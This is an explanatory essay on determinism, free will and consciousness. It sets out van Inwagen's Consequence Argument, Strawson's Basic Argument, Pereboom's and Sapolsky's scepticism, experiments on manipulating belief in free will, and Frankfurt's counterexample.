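# Free will and consciousness as possible illusions in a deterministic system, and what would show that a system's goals begin within it

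## Determinism, free will and consciousness: what the questions are

People have free will if they control their choices in a way that makes those choices up to them. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone has it. Much of the argument concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. A separate dispute is about whether conscious experience is what it seems to be. Some people conclude that free will is an illusion, some that consciousness is, and a few that both are.

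Carl Hoefer (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, describes a man called Ted who sees that a football game is starting on television, feels a bit thirsty, wants to repeat the pleasure of other Saturdays, and goes to the fridge for a beer. This small choice raises three questions. The first is whether Ted was free to stay on the sofa, or at least in control of getting up. The second is whether there was something it was like for him to be thirsty and to decide, and what that could be if his brain is a physical system. The third is whether the goal of having a beer came from Ted himself or from the upbringing, advertising and evolutionary history that made him a man who wants beer on Saturdays.

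### What determinism is and is not

Philosophers usually call the world deterministic if a complete description of its state at any time, plus a complete statement of its laws, logically entails a complete description of its state at any other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) also gives a somewhat stronger definition from the philosopher David Lewis, under which any two possible worlds that have our laws and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at every other time.

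Hoefer uses another example to explain why the definition concerns the whole world. Mary stays outside a little longer because a bright blue star catches her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day ago, so the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix what she would do. Fixing it would take the state of a sphere of space one light-month in radius. If a fundamental theory is deterministic, it also typically works in both directions in time, so the state of the world on Ted's Saturday fixes its state in 1900, just as its state in 1900 fixes what happens that Saturday. Determinism could be strictly false without changing anyone's worries much. If a few particles appeared at random once every thousand years, and everything else followed strict laws, Ted's position would be much the same.

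Determinism is often confused with fatalism, the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. If Ted is fated to get a beer, he will get one even if he stays on the sofa. If determinism is true, he gets the beer partly because he gets up, and things would have gone differently if he had not been thirsty. Similarly, if it is true today that Ted will fetch a beer tomorrow, it does not follow that he is unable to do anything else, because a statement can be true without being necessary. Almost all philosophers agree on this, so anyone who thinks determinism rules out free will needs a different argument.

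Determinism is also different from predictability, although a famous thought experiment links the two. In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature, and so could see the whole future as plainly as the past. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, point out that this is predictability in principle only. On a billiard table, a tiny difference in the first stroke can grow until it determines whether a ball drops into a pocket, so a player who knows the laws perfectly may still be unable to say where the ball will go. Nor does predictability imply determinism, since a man of regular habits may be easy to predict even in a world where chance plays a part.

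Determinism is also different from the claim that every event has a cause, though older writers commonly treated the two as the same. A cause can raise the chance of its effect without guaranteeing it. For example, radium makes a detector click even if nothing in the radium determines when the next atom will decay. So every event might have a cause in a world where determinism is false. Whether determinism implies that every event has a cause depends on what causation is, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

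### Physicalism, and why there are two illusion claims

Physicalism is the thesis that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an analogy from Lewis. Two pictures made of the same dots in the same places cannot differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are. Likewise, if physicalism is true, any possible world physically identical to ours is identical in every respect, including thoughts and feelings. Most philosophers now regard this condition as necessary but not sufficient for physicalism, since someone could accept it and still hold that minds are a different kind of thing from matter, which matter always gives rise to.

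Neither determinism nor physicalism implies the other. Determinism, as Lewis defines it, relates the world at one time to the world at other times, while physicalism relates the physical facts to all other facts. A world of immaterial souls that obeyed strict laws would be deterministic, but physicalism would be false there. In a world where atoms decay by chance but what they do fixes every thought, physicalism would be true and determinism false. Our own world may be of this second kind.

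"Free will is an illusion" and "consciousness is an illusion" need separate arguments. The usual case against free will starts from determinism, or from the broader claim that nobody can be the ultimate source of their actions, and it would apply to a soul governed by laws as much as to a brain. The case against consciousness starts from the difficulty of explaining how experience fits into a physical world, and it would be just as strong if some physical events were random. Its target is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which is narrower than what people ordinarily mean by "consciousness". A creature has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that creature. In philosophy of mind, illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, as people usually conceive it, seems to exist but does not. An illusionist can still grant that a person is awake,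 notices their thirst and can report it.

Linking the two claims requires a further premise. Allori and Bricmont mention the view that free action requires self-awareness and intentionality, which consciousness provides. Someone who thinks free action requires *felt* experience, and denies that such experience exists, must also deny free will. But someone else might think that Ted really feels thirst but doesn't choose freely, or that an agent with no experiences could weigh reasons and act on them freely.

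An illusion is something that seems to be the case but is not. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal when the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward, and psychologists have to explain why. In the case of free will, the supposed illusion might be Ted's impression that he could choose either the fridge or the sofa. A compatibilist, who thinks free will and determinism can go together, may accept determinism and reply that Ted had no false impression, because he felt that what he did depended on what he decided, and it did.

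Explaining why we seem to have free will or consciousness also does not prove that we lack it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had participants' hands moved to point at an icon. Participants reported a stronger feeling of having made the movement themselves if they heard the icon's name just beforehand. Wegner concludes that people merely infer their conscious will from the thoughts that come before an action, and that this will does not cause the action. The experiments give a reason to think the feeling can be mistaken, but visual experience can be mistaken too, and nobody infers from this that seeing has no causal link with what is seen. For consciousness, the difficulty is explaining the seeming itself. If it seems to Ted that his thirst has a felt quality, the illusionist has to say what this seeming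 is without treating it as another experience.

### Alternative possibilities, sourcehood and origin

Many philosophers define free will as whatever control people need in order to deserve praise or blame, regardless of any good that praising or blaming them would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism treats control and desert as separate matters, with good reason, since someone might think that people control their choices in every sense worth having and still deny, on ethical grounds, that anyone deserves to suffer for a choice.

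It is harder to say what the control consists in. Timpe, in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, uses the example of a drive to work to distinguish two conceptions. On the first, a commuter drives freely only if she could also have freely cycled or skipped work. She needs alternative possibilities, meaning more than one course of action genuinely open to her at the time. On the second, the most important condition is sourcehood, which means that her action must come from her in the relevant sense. The two conceptions are compatible, and some philosophers think that anyone who is the true source of an action also has alternatives.

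Philosophers who share a conception of free will can still disagree about whether determinism threatens it. A. J. Ayer and G. E. Moore understood "she could have cycled" to mean roughly that she would have cycled if she had chosen to, which can be true in a deterministic world. Peter van Inwagen also makes the ability to do otherwise central, but denies that determinism leaves room for it. Philosophers who focus on whether a person is the source of her actions are divided in the same way. For Harry Frankfurt, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, whether or not she could have had another. Robert Kane holds that ultimate control must lie in the agent and not in factors beyond her control, and that determinism rules this out.

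The dispute over sourcehood is largely about how far back to look for an action's origin. An action's proximate origin is the cause that directly produces it, and its ultimate origin is the first cause in the chain leading to it. Ted's thirst and his memory of other Saturdays are close to the action, and Hoefer remarks that they look more like good reasons for getting a beer than like outside forces. The state of the world in 1900 looks quite different, but if determinism is true, that state and the laws of nature together also entail that Ted gets up.

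The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) traces this contrast to Aristotle, who called an action voluntary when its origin is "in us" and the agent knows the circumstances. Asked how a man can be responsible for choices that flow from his character, Aristotle replied that his earlier choices helped to form it. But those choices had origins too, so the same question applies to them. The Stoic Chrysippus required only that the proximate origin be in the agent. He held that an action is up to you if it comes about through your own choice among the options as you perceive them, even though earlier causes determined that choice. His opponents also require, as Michael McKenna formulates their demand without endorsing it, that the agent contribute some necessary ingredient that cannot be traced back to sufficient causes independent of the agent. No human being in a deterministic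 world meets that standard, and compatibilists and their critics disagree about whether anyone should have to.

### The positions and how many philosophers hold them

Incompatibilism is the view that no agent in a deterministic world can have free will. Incompatibilists disagree about whether our world is deterministic. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, hold that people have free will and that some choices are therefore undetermined. Hard determinists hold that determinism is true and that nobody has free will. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will, whether because of determinism or for other reasons, and some think it is impossible for creatures like us in any world. Carroll (2026), in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, introduces Caruso, a current sceptic, as a philosopher who denies free will but still favours making good choices.

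In October and November 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers answered a questionnaire about their views. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each position. About 1,750 answered on free will and about 1,000 on consciousness.

| Question | Position | What its holders think | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism | An agent in a deterministic world can have free will | 59.2% |
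| | Libertarianism | People have free will, and it requires some undetermined choices | 18.8% |
| | No free will | Nobody has free will | 11.2% |
| | Other | | 11.4% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism | A conscious state is one that plays a certain causal role, whatever it consists of | 33.0% |
| | Dualism | Conscious states are something over and above the physical | 22.0% |
| | Identity theory | Conscious states are brain states | 13.3% |
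| | Panpsychism | Consciousness, or something like it, is a basic feature of matter | 7.5% |
| | Eliminativism | Consciousness, at least as usually conceived, does not exist | 4.5% |
| | Other | | 22.7% |

Illusionism was not listed by name, and the closest option was eliminativism. On a separate question, 51.9% favoured physicalism about the mind and 32.1% rejected it, so most physicalists evidently do not think consciousness is an illusion. Most respondents (62.4%) said there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, roughly the problem of why brain activity comes with experience at all. Only 3.4% thought any AI systems of the time were conscious, compared with 39.2% for future systems, and these answers predate today's language models.

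The figures show which views have support among English-publishing philosophers, not which are true, and only 23% of those invited completed the questionnaire. Compatibilism had gained 3.5 points relative to the other answers at comparable departments since a similar survey in 2009. The general public seems less settled about consciousness than about other bodily processes. In *Lay perspectives on the physical and non-physical nature of consciousness* (2025), participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul leaned towards non-physical answers.

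### What physics leaves open

Classical mechanics, the theory behind Laplace's picture, is not perfectly deterministic. Under Newton's laws, gravity can fling an object off to infinity in a finite time in contrived arrangements. The same laws permit the reverse, so an object can arrive from infinity even though nothing in the earlier state of the world determined that it would. Determinism also fails in some models of general relativity, such as those with a singularity that is not hidden inside a black hole, because anything might come out of it.

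Most people who think physics has refuted determinism have quantum mechanics in mind. The textbook version of the theory has two rules. Between measurements, a system's wave function, the mathematical description of its state, changes deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation. When the system is measured, the wave function jumps at random to one outcome, and the theory gives only the probability of each possible outcome. *Was Schrödinger ever a determinist?* (2026) calls the coexistence of these two rules a fundamental tension on which quantum physics still rests.

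Some versions of quantum mechanics have no random jump. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and move by deterministic laws. Allori and Bricmont explain that it yields all the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, provided the particles' starting positions follow a certain statistical distribution. Probability in this theory reflects ignorance of the particles' exact positions, which nobody inside the world can remove. The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic, because the wave function never jumps and every outcome occurs in some branch of reality. Hoefer notes that Bohm's theory is seriously limited because its extensions do not yet offer an alternative to the field theories of modern particle physics, and one of them reintroduces chance.

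Physicists are divided over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses. In it, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, which in its usual form is the source of the random jump, 15% favoured many worlds and 7% favoured Bohm's theory. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct; the others regarded it as adequate or as a useful tool. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) finds no compelling reason to suppose either determinism or indeterminism, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

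Uncertainty about determinism matters more to some positions than to others. Hard determinists need determinism to be true, at least approximately, of human action. Libertarians need it to be false in processes that affect human action, since chance in the decay of radium does not by itself give Ted more control over whether he gets up. The views of compatibilists, and of sceptics who think free will is impossible either way, do not depend on whether determinism is true.

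## The case that free will is an illusion

Free-will sceptics rely mainly on two arguments. In his Consequence Argument, Peter van Inwagen argues that nobody in a deterministic world could ever have acted otherwise. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument is about where people's characters come from, and it works equally well if determinism is false. Van Inwagen himself believes that people have free will and infers that determinism is false. Someone who accepts his argument but thinks determinism is true must conclude instead that people are mistaken whenever they think they could have acted otherwise.

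### The Consequence Argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, van Inwagen (1975) argued that determinism conflicts with the ability to act otherwise. His book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) contains three formal versions of the argument. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including what we are doing now, are not up to us either.

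Put this way, the argument looks a lot like the fatalist's mistake of treating whatever is true as necessary. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail that Ted gets up, but his getting up is not logically necessary, because the past and the laws could have been different. Van Inwagen needs a weaker kind of necessity that the past and the laws have and that passes to whatever they entail.

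He also has to connect two vocabularies. As he explains in *Ginet's Principle*, definitions of determinism are about worlds and propositions, while the free-will thesis is about agents and their abilities, which makes it hard to deduce anything about one from the other. In the best-known version of the argument, an operator written N makes the connection. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Van Inwagen proposes two rules for it:

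- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- **Beta:** if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Alpha seems valid, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Van Inwagen illustrates Beta with the sun exploding in the year 2000. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends if it explodes, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

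In the derivation, H is the complete state of the world at some time before any agents existed, L is all the laws of nature, and P is any truth, such as "Ted gets up". The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H and L) → P) | Definition of determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Line 2, by Alpha |
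| 4 | NH | Premise: the past is fixed |
| 5 | N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta |
| 6 | NL | Premise: the laws are fixed |
| 7 | NP | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta |

Line 1 is the claim that the laws and the state of the world in, for example, the age of the dinosaurs together entail that Ted gets up. Line 2 is the same claim with the past and the laws separated. Nobody has a choice about this connection, because it is a matter of logic (line 3). Nobody has a choice about the age of the dinosaurs either (line 4). So by Beta, nobody has a choice about the fact that if the laws hold, Ted gets up (line 5). Nobody has a choice about the laws (line 6), so by Beta again, nobody has or ever had a choice about whether Ted gets up. Since P could be any truth, the same applies to everything anyone does.

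Early critics attacked Beta by interpreting "able to do something" as "would do it if one tried". Then the premises are true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed, but the conclusion is false, because Ted would have stayed on the sofa if he had tried. Incompatibilists replied that Beta is more plausible than any such account of ability, and pointed out that even many compatibilists had given up the simplest ones.

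### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta that does not depend on a compatibilist account of ability. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". *The Consequence Argument* sets out the proof. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about the logical truth "if p, then if q, then p and q". Applying Beta first with Np and then with Nq gives N(p and q).

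Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin yesterday, although someone could have. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of its not landing tails. But someone did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other. So the combined principle is false, and since Alpha seems valid, Beta must be invalid. Van Inwagen accepted this conclusion in 2000.

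He may have conceded too quickly. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the example works only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only for those who deny a principle called conditional excluded middle. Applied to the coin, the principle is that either it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have. Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals includes this principle, and Beta is valid on his theory. If the coin would have landed heads, then someone could have got heads by tossing it, so someone did have a choice about whether it landed heads. Lewis's rival theory lacks the principle, and it does seem odd that there should be a fact about how an untossed fair coin would have landed.

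Van Inwagen's own solution was to replace N with a stronger operator, N*. "N*p" means that p is true and would still have been true if people had done anything else they have ever been able to do. If p *might* have been false in any of these cases, N*p does not hold. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because someone could have tossed it, and then it might have landed heads. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* reports that N* also avoids other counterexamples to Beta, and then argues for a further improvement.

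In 1998, Finch and Warfield proposed another repair, which keeps N and weakens Beta. Their rule is that if Np, and it is *logically necessary* that if p then q, then Nq. The argument then needs only two premises: nobody has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and together they entail P. Since the first premise already covers both the past and the laws, the argument doesn't have to combine two separate "no choice" claims, which was the step that failed for the coin.

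These repairs deal with the logical problem but draw attention to the premises. Ted obviously cannot change the laws of nature, but it is less obvious that he cannot do anything such that, if he did it, the laws would have been different.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis, whose definition of determinism appeared earlier, argued in 1981 that these are different abilities. Suppose determinism is true, and Lewis did not raise his hand to vote at a department meeting but was able to. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have had to be different. An incompatibilist may say that Lewis would then need an incredible power over the past or the laws. Lewis replies that this confuses two claims:

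- I was able to do something such that, if I had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
- I was able to do something such that, if I had done it, I would thereby have *caused* the past or the laws to be different.

A compatibilist has to accept the claim without "caused", but only the claim with "caused" is absurd. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if he had raised his hand, history would have been exactly the same until shortly before his decision, and the laws would have been very slightly different, allowing events to take another course. This divergence would have come before he raised his hand, so raising his hand would not have caused it. Other philosophers keep the laws fixed and say that history would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. That sounds stranger, but raising his hand would not have caused that difference either.

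The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilism defends Lewis on the grounds that using an ability always depends partly on circumstances outside our control, whether or not determinism is true. It also suggests that the past seems fixed and the future does not because causes come before their effects, so nothing we do now can affect what has already happened. Incompatibilists can accept both points and still say that people can do only what the actual past and the actual laws allow, which would mean that nobody in a deterministic world can ever do otherwise.

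Van Inwagen wanted to start from premises that everyone must accept. One such premise is that I did not cause the laws of nature, but it is too weak to support his conclusion. The conclusion does follow from the stronger premise that nobody can do anything that would require a different past or different laws, but compatibilists reject that premise. The Consequence Argument therefore does not refute compatibilism, but it shows that compatibilists have to accept a surprising claim, that people can do things that would require a different past or different laws. Anyone who finds that claim unbelievable has a good reason to be an incompatibilist.

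### The Basic Argument

Strawson's (1994) argument in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* avoids these questions about laws and abilities. He argues that nothing can be the cause of itself, but that to be truly morally responsible for your actions, you would have to be the cause of yourself, at least in certain crucial mental respects. He concludes that nobody is truly morally responsible for anything.

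Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by true responsibility. If people have it, then it at least makes sense to suppose that it could be just to punish some of them with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. Someone can understand this idea without believing in heaven or hell, and many atheists have thought that people are responsible in this way. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson also describes it more plainly, as a kind of desert that could make punishment fair even if punishing had no practical justification.

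One of his examples is a shopper who arrives at a shop on the evening of a national holiday to buy a cake with her last ten pounds. On the steps, someone is collecting money for the charity Oxfam. Suppose she buys the cake. In Strawson's fuller version, the argument then runs like this:

1. She acts for a reason, and what she does for a reason depends on how she is mentally, for example on how much she cares about strangers.
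2. So to be truly responsible for buying the cake, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and must have succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must also be truly responsible for those earlier preferences, values or ideals.
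6. So she must have chosen them too, using still earlier ones, and so on without end.

True responsibility would therefore require her to have completed an infinite series of choices. But the series stops in early childhood, with genes and experiences she did not choose.

Strawson accepts that people can change. The shopper might decide to become more generous, and succeed. But whether she wants to change, how she goes about it and how well it works all depend on what she is already like. The lawyer Clarence Darrow made a similar point in court in 1924, saying of a young client from a wealthy family, "He did not make himself."

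None of the six steps relies on determinism. If a random event in the shopper's brain tipped her towards the cake, or random events in her childhood made her less generous, she is no more responsible for those events than for her genes. Robert Kane, a libertarian, holds that people partly make themselves through difficult choices in which the outcome of their effort is undetermined. Strawson asks why someone whose effort happens to turn out well is not merely lucky.

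He replies similarly to anyone who thinks the shopper has a self that is independent of her character and considers her desires before making the final decision. This self would also decide as it does because of how it is, so she would have to be responsible for how *it* is.

### Must responsibility go all the way back?

The most important premise is step 2, and Strawson agrees that this is the one his opponents must reject. He thinks ordinary people already half accept it, because they feel responsible for their characters even though they cannot remember choosing them. Several thinkers have accepted it explicitly. Kant held that a person must make himself good or evil, since otherwise he could not be responsible for being either, and the historian E. H. Carr thought that normal adults are morally responsible for their own personalities. They were sure that people are responsible, so they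 concluded that people somehow make themselves. Strawson reports that in fifteen years only two of his students, both religious, had rejected the Basic Argument.

But if a sane adult knows what she is doing and nobody is forcing her, most of us hold her responsible without asking where her values came from. Strawson admits that this attitude also runs deep, and he thinks it comes from the experience of choosing. The shopper, fully aware that she is choosing between the collecting tin and the cake, feels that the choice is entirely up to her. Strawson considers this feeling an illusion, but she will probably still have it if she believes in determinism, or even if she accepts the Basic Argument.

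Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, draws a different conclusion from the same conflict. Philosophers who study moral luck ask whether factors outside a person's control can affect how much praise or blame she deserves. Hartman argues from this debate that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the requirement that people create themselves. If so, Strawson needs more than an appeal to common sense to establish step 2. Hartman also considers the Basic Argument unsound.

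Daniel Dennett raised another difficulty in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), using an old puzzle about mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so it seems there can never have been any. Mammals in fact evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals, and the puzzle wrongly assumes a sharp line between the two. Perhaps children become responsible gradually too, without a first act of self-creation.

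This explains well how people acquire self-control and the ability to weigh reasons. It is less convincing as an account of heaven-and-hell responsibility, because it is hard to see how a series of small changes, none of them ultimately up to the child, could make eternal punishment just. Strawson therefore seems right about the kind of responsibility he describes. He also accepts that adults can be fully responsible in the compatibilist sense, which does not require them to have made themselves. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of responsibility blame and punishment require.

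### What Pereboom denies and what he keeps

Derk Pereboom's hard incompatibilism is more precise about what we lose if we don't have free will. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later work, he denies that people have the kind of free will that "basic desert" requires. A wrongdoer deserves blame in the basic sense if he deserves it just because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good.

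Pereboom thinks that determinism rules out the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, because it traces every action to causes beyond the agent's control. He supports this with four cases involving manipulation. If an action is partly undetermined, he argues, nothing about the agent settles whether it happens. An agent could deserve blame if she caused her choices and nothing caused her to make them. Pereboom thinks this idea may be coherent, but that our best physical theories make such agents unlikely. Unlike Strawson, he therefore holds that people could have had this kind of free will but probably do not.

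He thinks that people can still deliberate if determinism is true. Ted can sensibly consider whether to get a beer as long as he does not yet know what he will do and believes that what he does will depend on his decision. Both conditions can hold in a deterministic world. People also still act for reasons, and their actions can still be right or wrong.

Pereboom also keeps a forward-looking form of blame. If a friend lies to you, you can confront him so that he recognises what he did, stops doing it and repairs the friendship. For dangerous criminals, Pereboom proposes something like quarantine. The state may isolate a person with a deadly infectious disease even though she does not deserve it, but it may not treat her more harshly than safety requires, and it should try to cure her. In the same way, it may confine violent people while trying to rehabilitate them, but may not make them suffer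 on the grounds that they deserve it.

Saul Smilansky objects that this would be hard to put into practice. He argues that if prisoners do not deserve confinement, justice requires the state to compensate them by making prison very pleasant, and prison would then deter no one. Pereboom can answer that people in quarantine are entitled to decent conditions but not luxury. Even so, giving up desert could change what the state owes offenders as well as why it confines them.

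### Sapolsky's biological case

The biologist Robert Sapolsky reaches similar practical conclusions in *Determined* (2023), but by tracing the causes of behaviour back in time. Suppose a man pulled a trigger because certain neurons fired a moment earlier. What he had just seen and how stressed he was affected those neurons, and his hormone levels over the previous days affected how he reacted to the stress. Earlier causes include the experiences that shaped his brain in adolescence and childhood, conditions in the womb, his genes, and the culture and evolutionary history behind all of these. Sapolsky challenges believers in free will to find a neuron whose activity was independent of this whole history.

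He also considers attempts to find free will in chaos, complexity and quantum physics. Chaotic systems are unpredictable, but they can still be deterministic. Complex systems have properties that their parts lack, but what the parts do is still caused. He argues that if quantum events did affect behaviour, they would make it random rather than free.

The main criticism, made by philosophers such as John Martin Fischer, is that Sapolsky sets the wrong test for free will. Compatibilists accept that every neuron has a causal history but deny that free will requires a neuron without one, so listing more causes does not count against their view. To refute them, Sapolsky would need a philosophical argument that control over one's choices must be independent of the past, and the Basic Argument is the obvious candidate.

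Sapolsky's evidence may matter more for particular people than for free will in general. If damage before birth or severe childhood neglect has left someone with poor self-control, a compatibilist can also conclude that this person is less to blame. But that judgement relies on a contrast with people whose self-control is intact, while on Sapolsky's view nobody is ever to blame. Most such findings are also statistical. They show that a factor makes some behaviour more likely, not that the behaviour had to happen.

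### Would it be harmful to stop believing in free will?

Smilansky agrees with the sceptics that people lack the kind of free will that would make them ultimately responsible, but he thinks it is mostly good that they believe otherwise. He argues in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000) that this false belief supports important parts of morality. People who thought that nobody could ultimately help what they did might feel less remorse, take less pride in their achievements and care less about whether the state punishes only the guilty. Most people already have the belief, so he does not propose deceiving anyone, but he thinks it could be dangerous to take the belief away.

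Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known experimental support for this worry in 2008. In one experiment, 30 students read a passage from Francis Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that either argued against free will or did not mention it. They then did arithmetic problems on a computer that, supposedly because of a glitch, would show the answers unless they pressed a key. In a second experiment, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will, then took a test on which some of them could mark their own answers and pay themselves for each correct one. In both experiments, those who had read the material against free will believed in free will less and cheated more.

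Other researchers then reported that weakening belief in free will made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful. Participants also favoured less retributive punishment, a result more welcome to sceptics. But several attempts to repeat the main findings failed. Monroe and colleagues (2017) found no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) had trouble changing people's beliefs reliably, and found little sign of a link between those beliefs and cheating.

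*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler was a co-author. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so the last column shows the effects after two different corrections for this bias.

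| Outcome of weakening belief in free will | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
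| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

Reading arguments against free will seems to change people's beliefs a little. The effect was larger when researchers measured belief straight away (−0.38) than after another task (−0.21), so it probably fades quickly. The effect on antisocial behaviour came mostly from small studies and disappeared after correction. The corrections are less reliable for cheating, conformity and punishment because so few experiments tested them, but the uncorrected effects on these were not statistically significant either.

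There is little independent evidence that the manipulation affects behaviour only when it changes beliefs. For antisocial behaviour, Genschow and colleagues found about the same effect in experiments that had confirmed a change in belief (0.30) as in the others (0.37). For cheating, the average effect was 0.94 in the three experiments that had confirmed a change and 0.02 in the other five, but three of the four effects behind the higher figure came from Vohs and Schooler's original paper.

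The researchers also examined significant results from 49 experiments on various behaviours, attitudes and mental processes. If the effects are real, very low p-values should be more common than values just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers found a slight pattern of this kind, but it was no longer significant once they removed the strongest result. They also found no clear evidence that the effects were absent.

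This leaves Smilansky's claim without much experimental support, but the experiments are also a weak test of it. He worries about what would happen if a whole society stopped believing in free will, whereas the participants read a short text and mostly kept believing in it. The texts also weakened belief in dualism about as much as belief in free will, and made people slightly more fatalistic, so even a reliable effect on behaviour might have had another cause. The same limits apply to the hope, common among sceptics, that people would become less vindictive if they stopped believing in free will. And if Strawson is right that the feeling of freedom survives even when someone accepts his argument, it may be very hard to find out how people would behave without that feeling.

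## The case that a determined agent can be free

Compatibilists can accept much of what the sceptics say about Ted. He did not make himself, and if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature entail that he gets up from the sofa. But they would also entail the movements of a sleepwalker who opened the fridge, and Ted has more control over what he does than the sleepwalker. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that judges rely on this difference when they blame someone for a planned crime but not a sleepwalker for an accidental harm. Compatibilists look for the difference inside the agent. They disagree about which inner structure makes an action someone's own, but they agree that it could exist in a deterministic world.

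Early modern compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke held that a person acts freely if her strongest desires cause her action and nothing outside her gets in the way. Like Ayer and Moore after them, they took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that any deeper freedom makes no sense. Locke thought that asking whether a man is free to will what he wills supposes one will behind another, without end.

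If acting freely only requires that a person would have done otherwise had she tried or wanted to, too many actions count as free. List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, describes someone with an obsession so deep that he cannot try to do anything else. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried. Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, gives a similar case in which a hypnotist has stopped someone from wanting to go for a walk. She would go if she wanted to, but she is not free to want it. Later compatibilists therefore needed either a better account of the ability to do otherwise or an account of freedom that does not require it.

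### Frankfurt's case

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to the widespread assumption that someone is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In a common version, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith but would rather not get involved. He has secretly gained the power to control Jones's brain, and he watches while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against shooting, Black would make him decide to shoot. But Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had never existed.

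When people have no alternative, that is usually why they act as they do. Black makes it impossible for Jones to do otherwise, but he has nothing to do with why Jones shoots. Frankfurt concluded that lacking an alternative excuses people only when it explains their action.

Compatibilism does not follow from Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. If determinism is true, earlier causes do explain why Jones shoots, and they might remove his responsibility for some reason other than leaving him no alternative. Derk Pereboom accepts Frankfurt's conclusion and is still a sceptic about free will.

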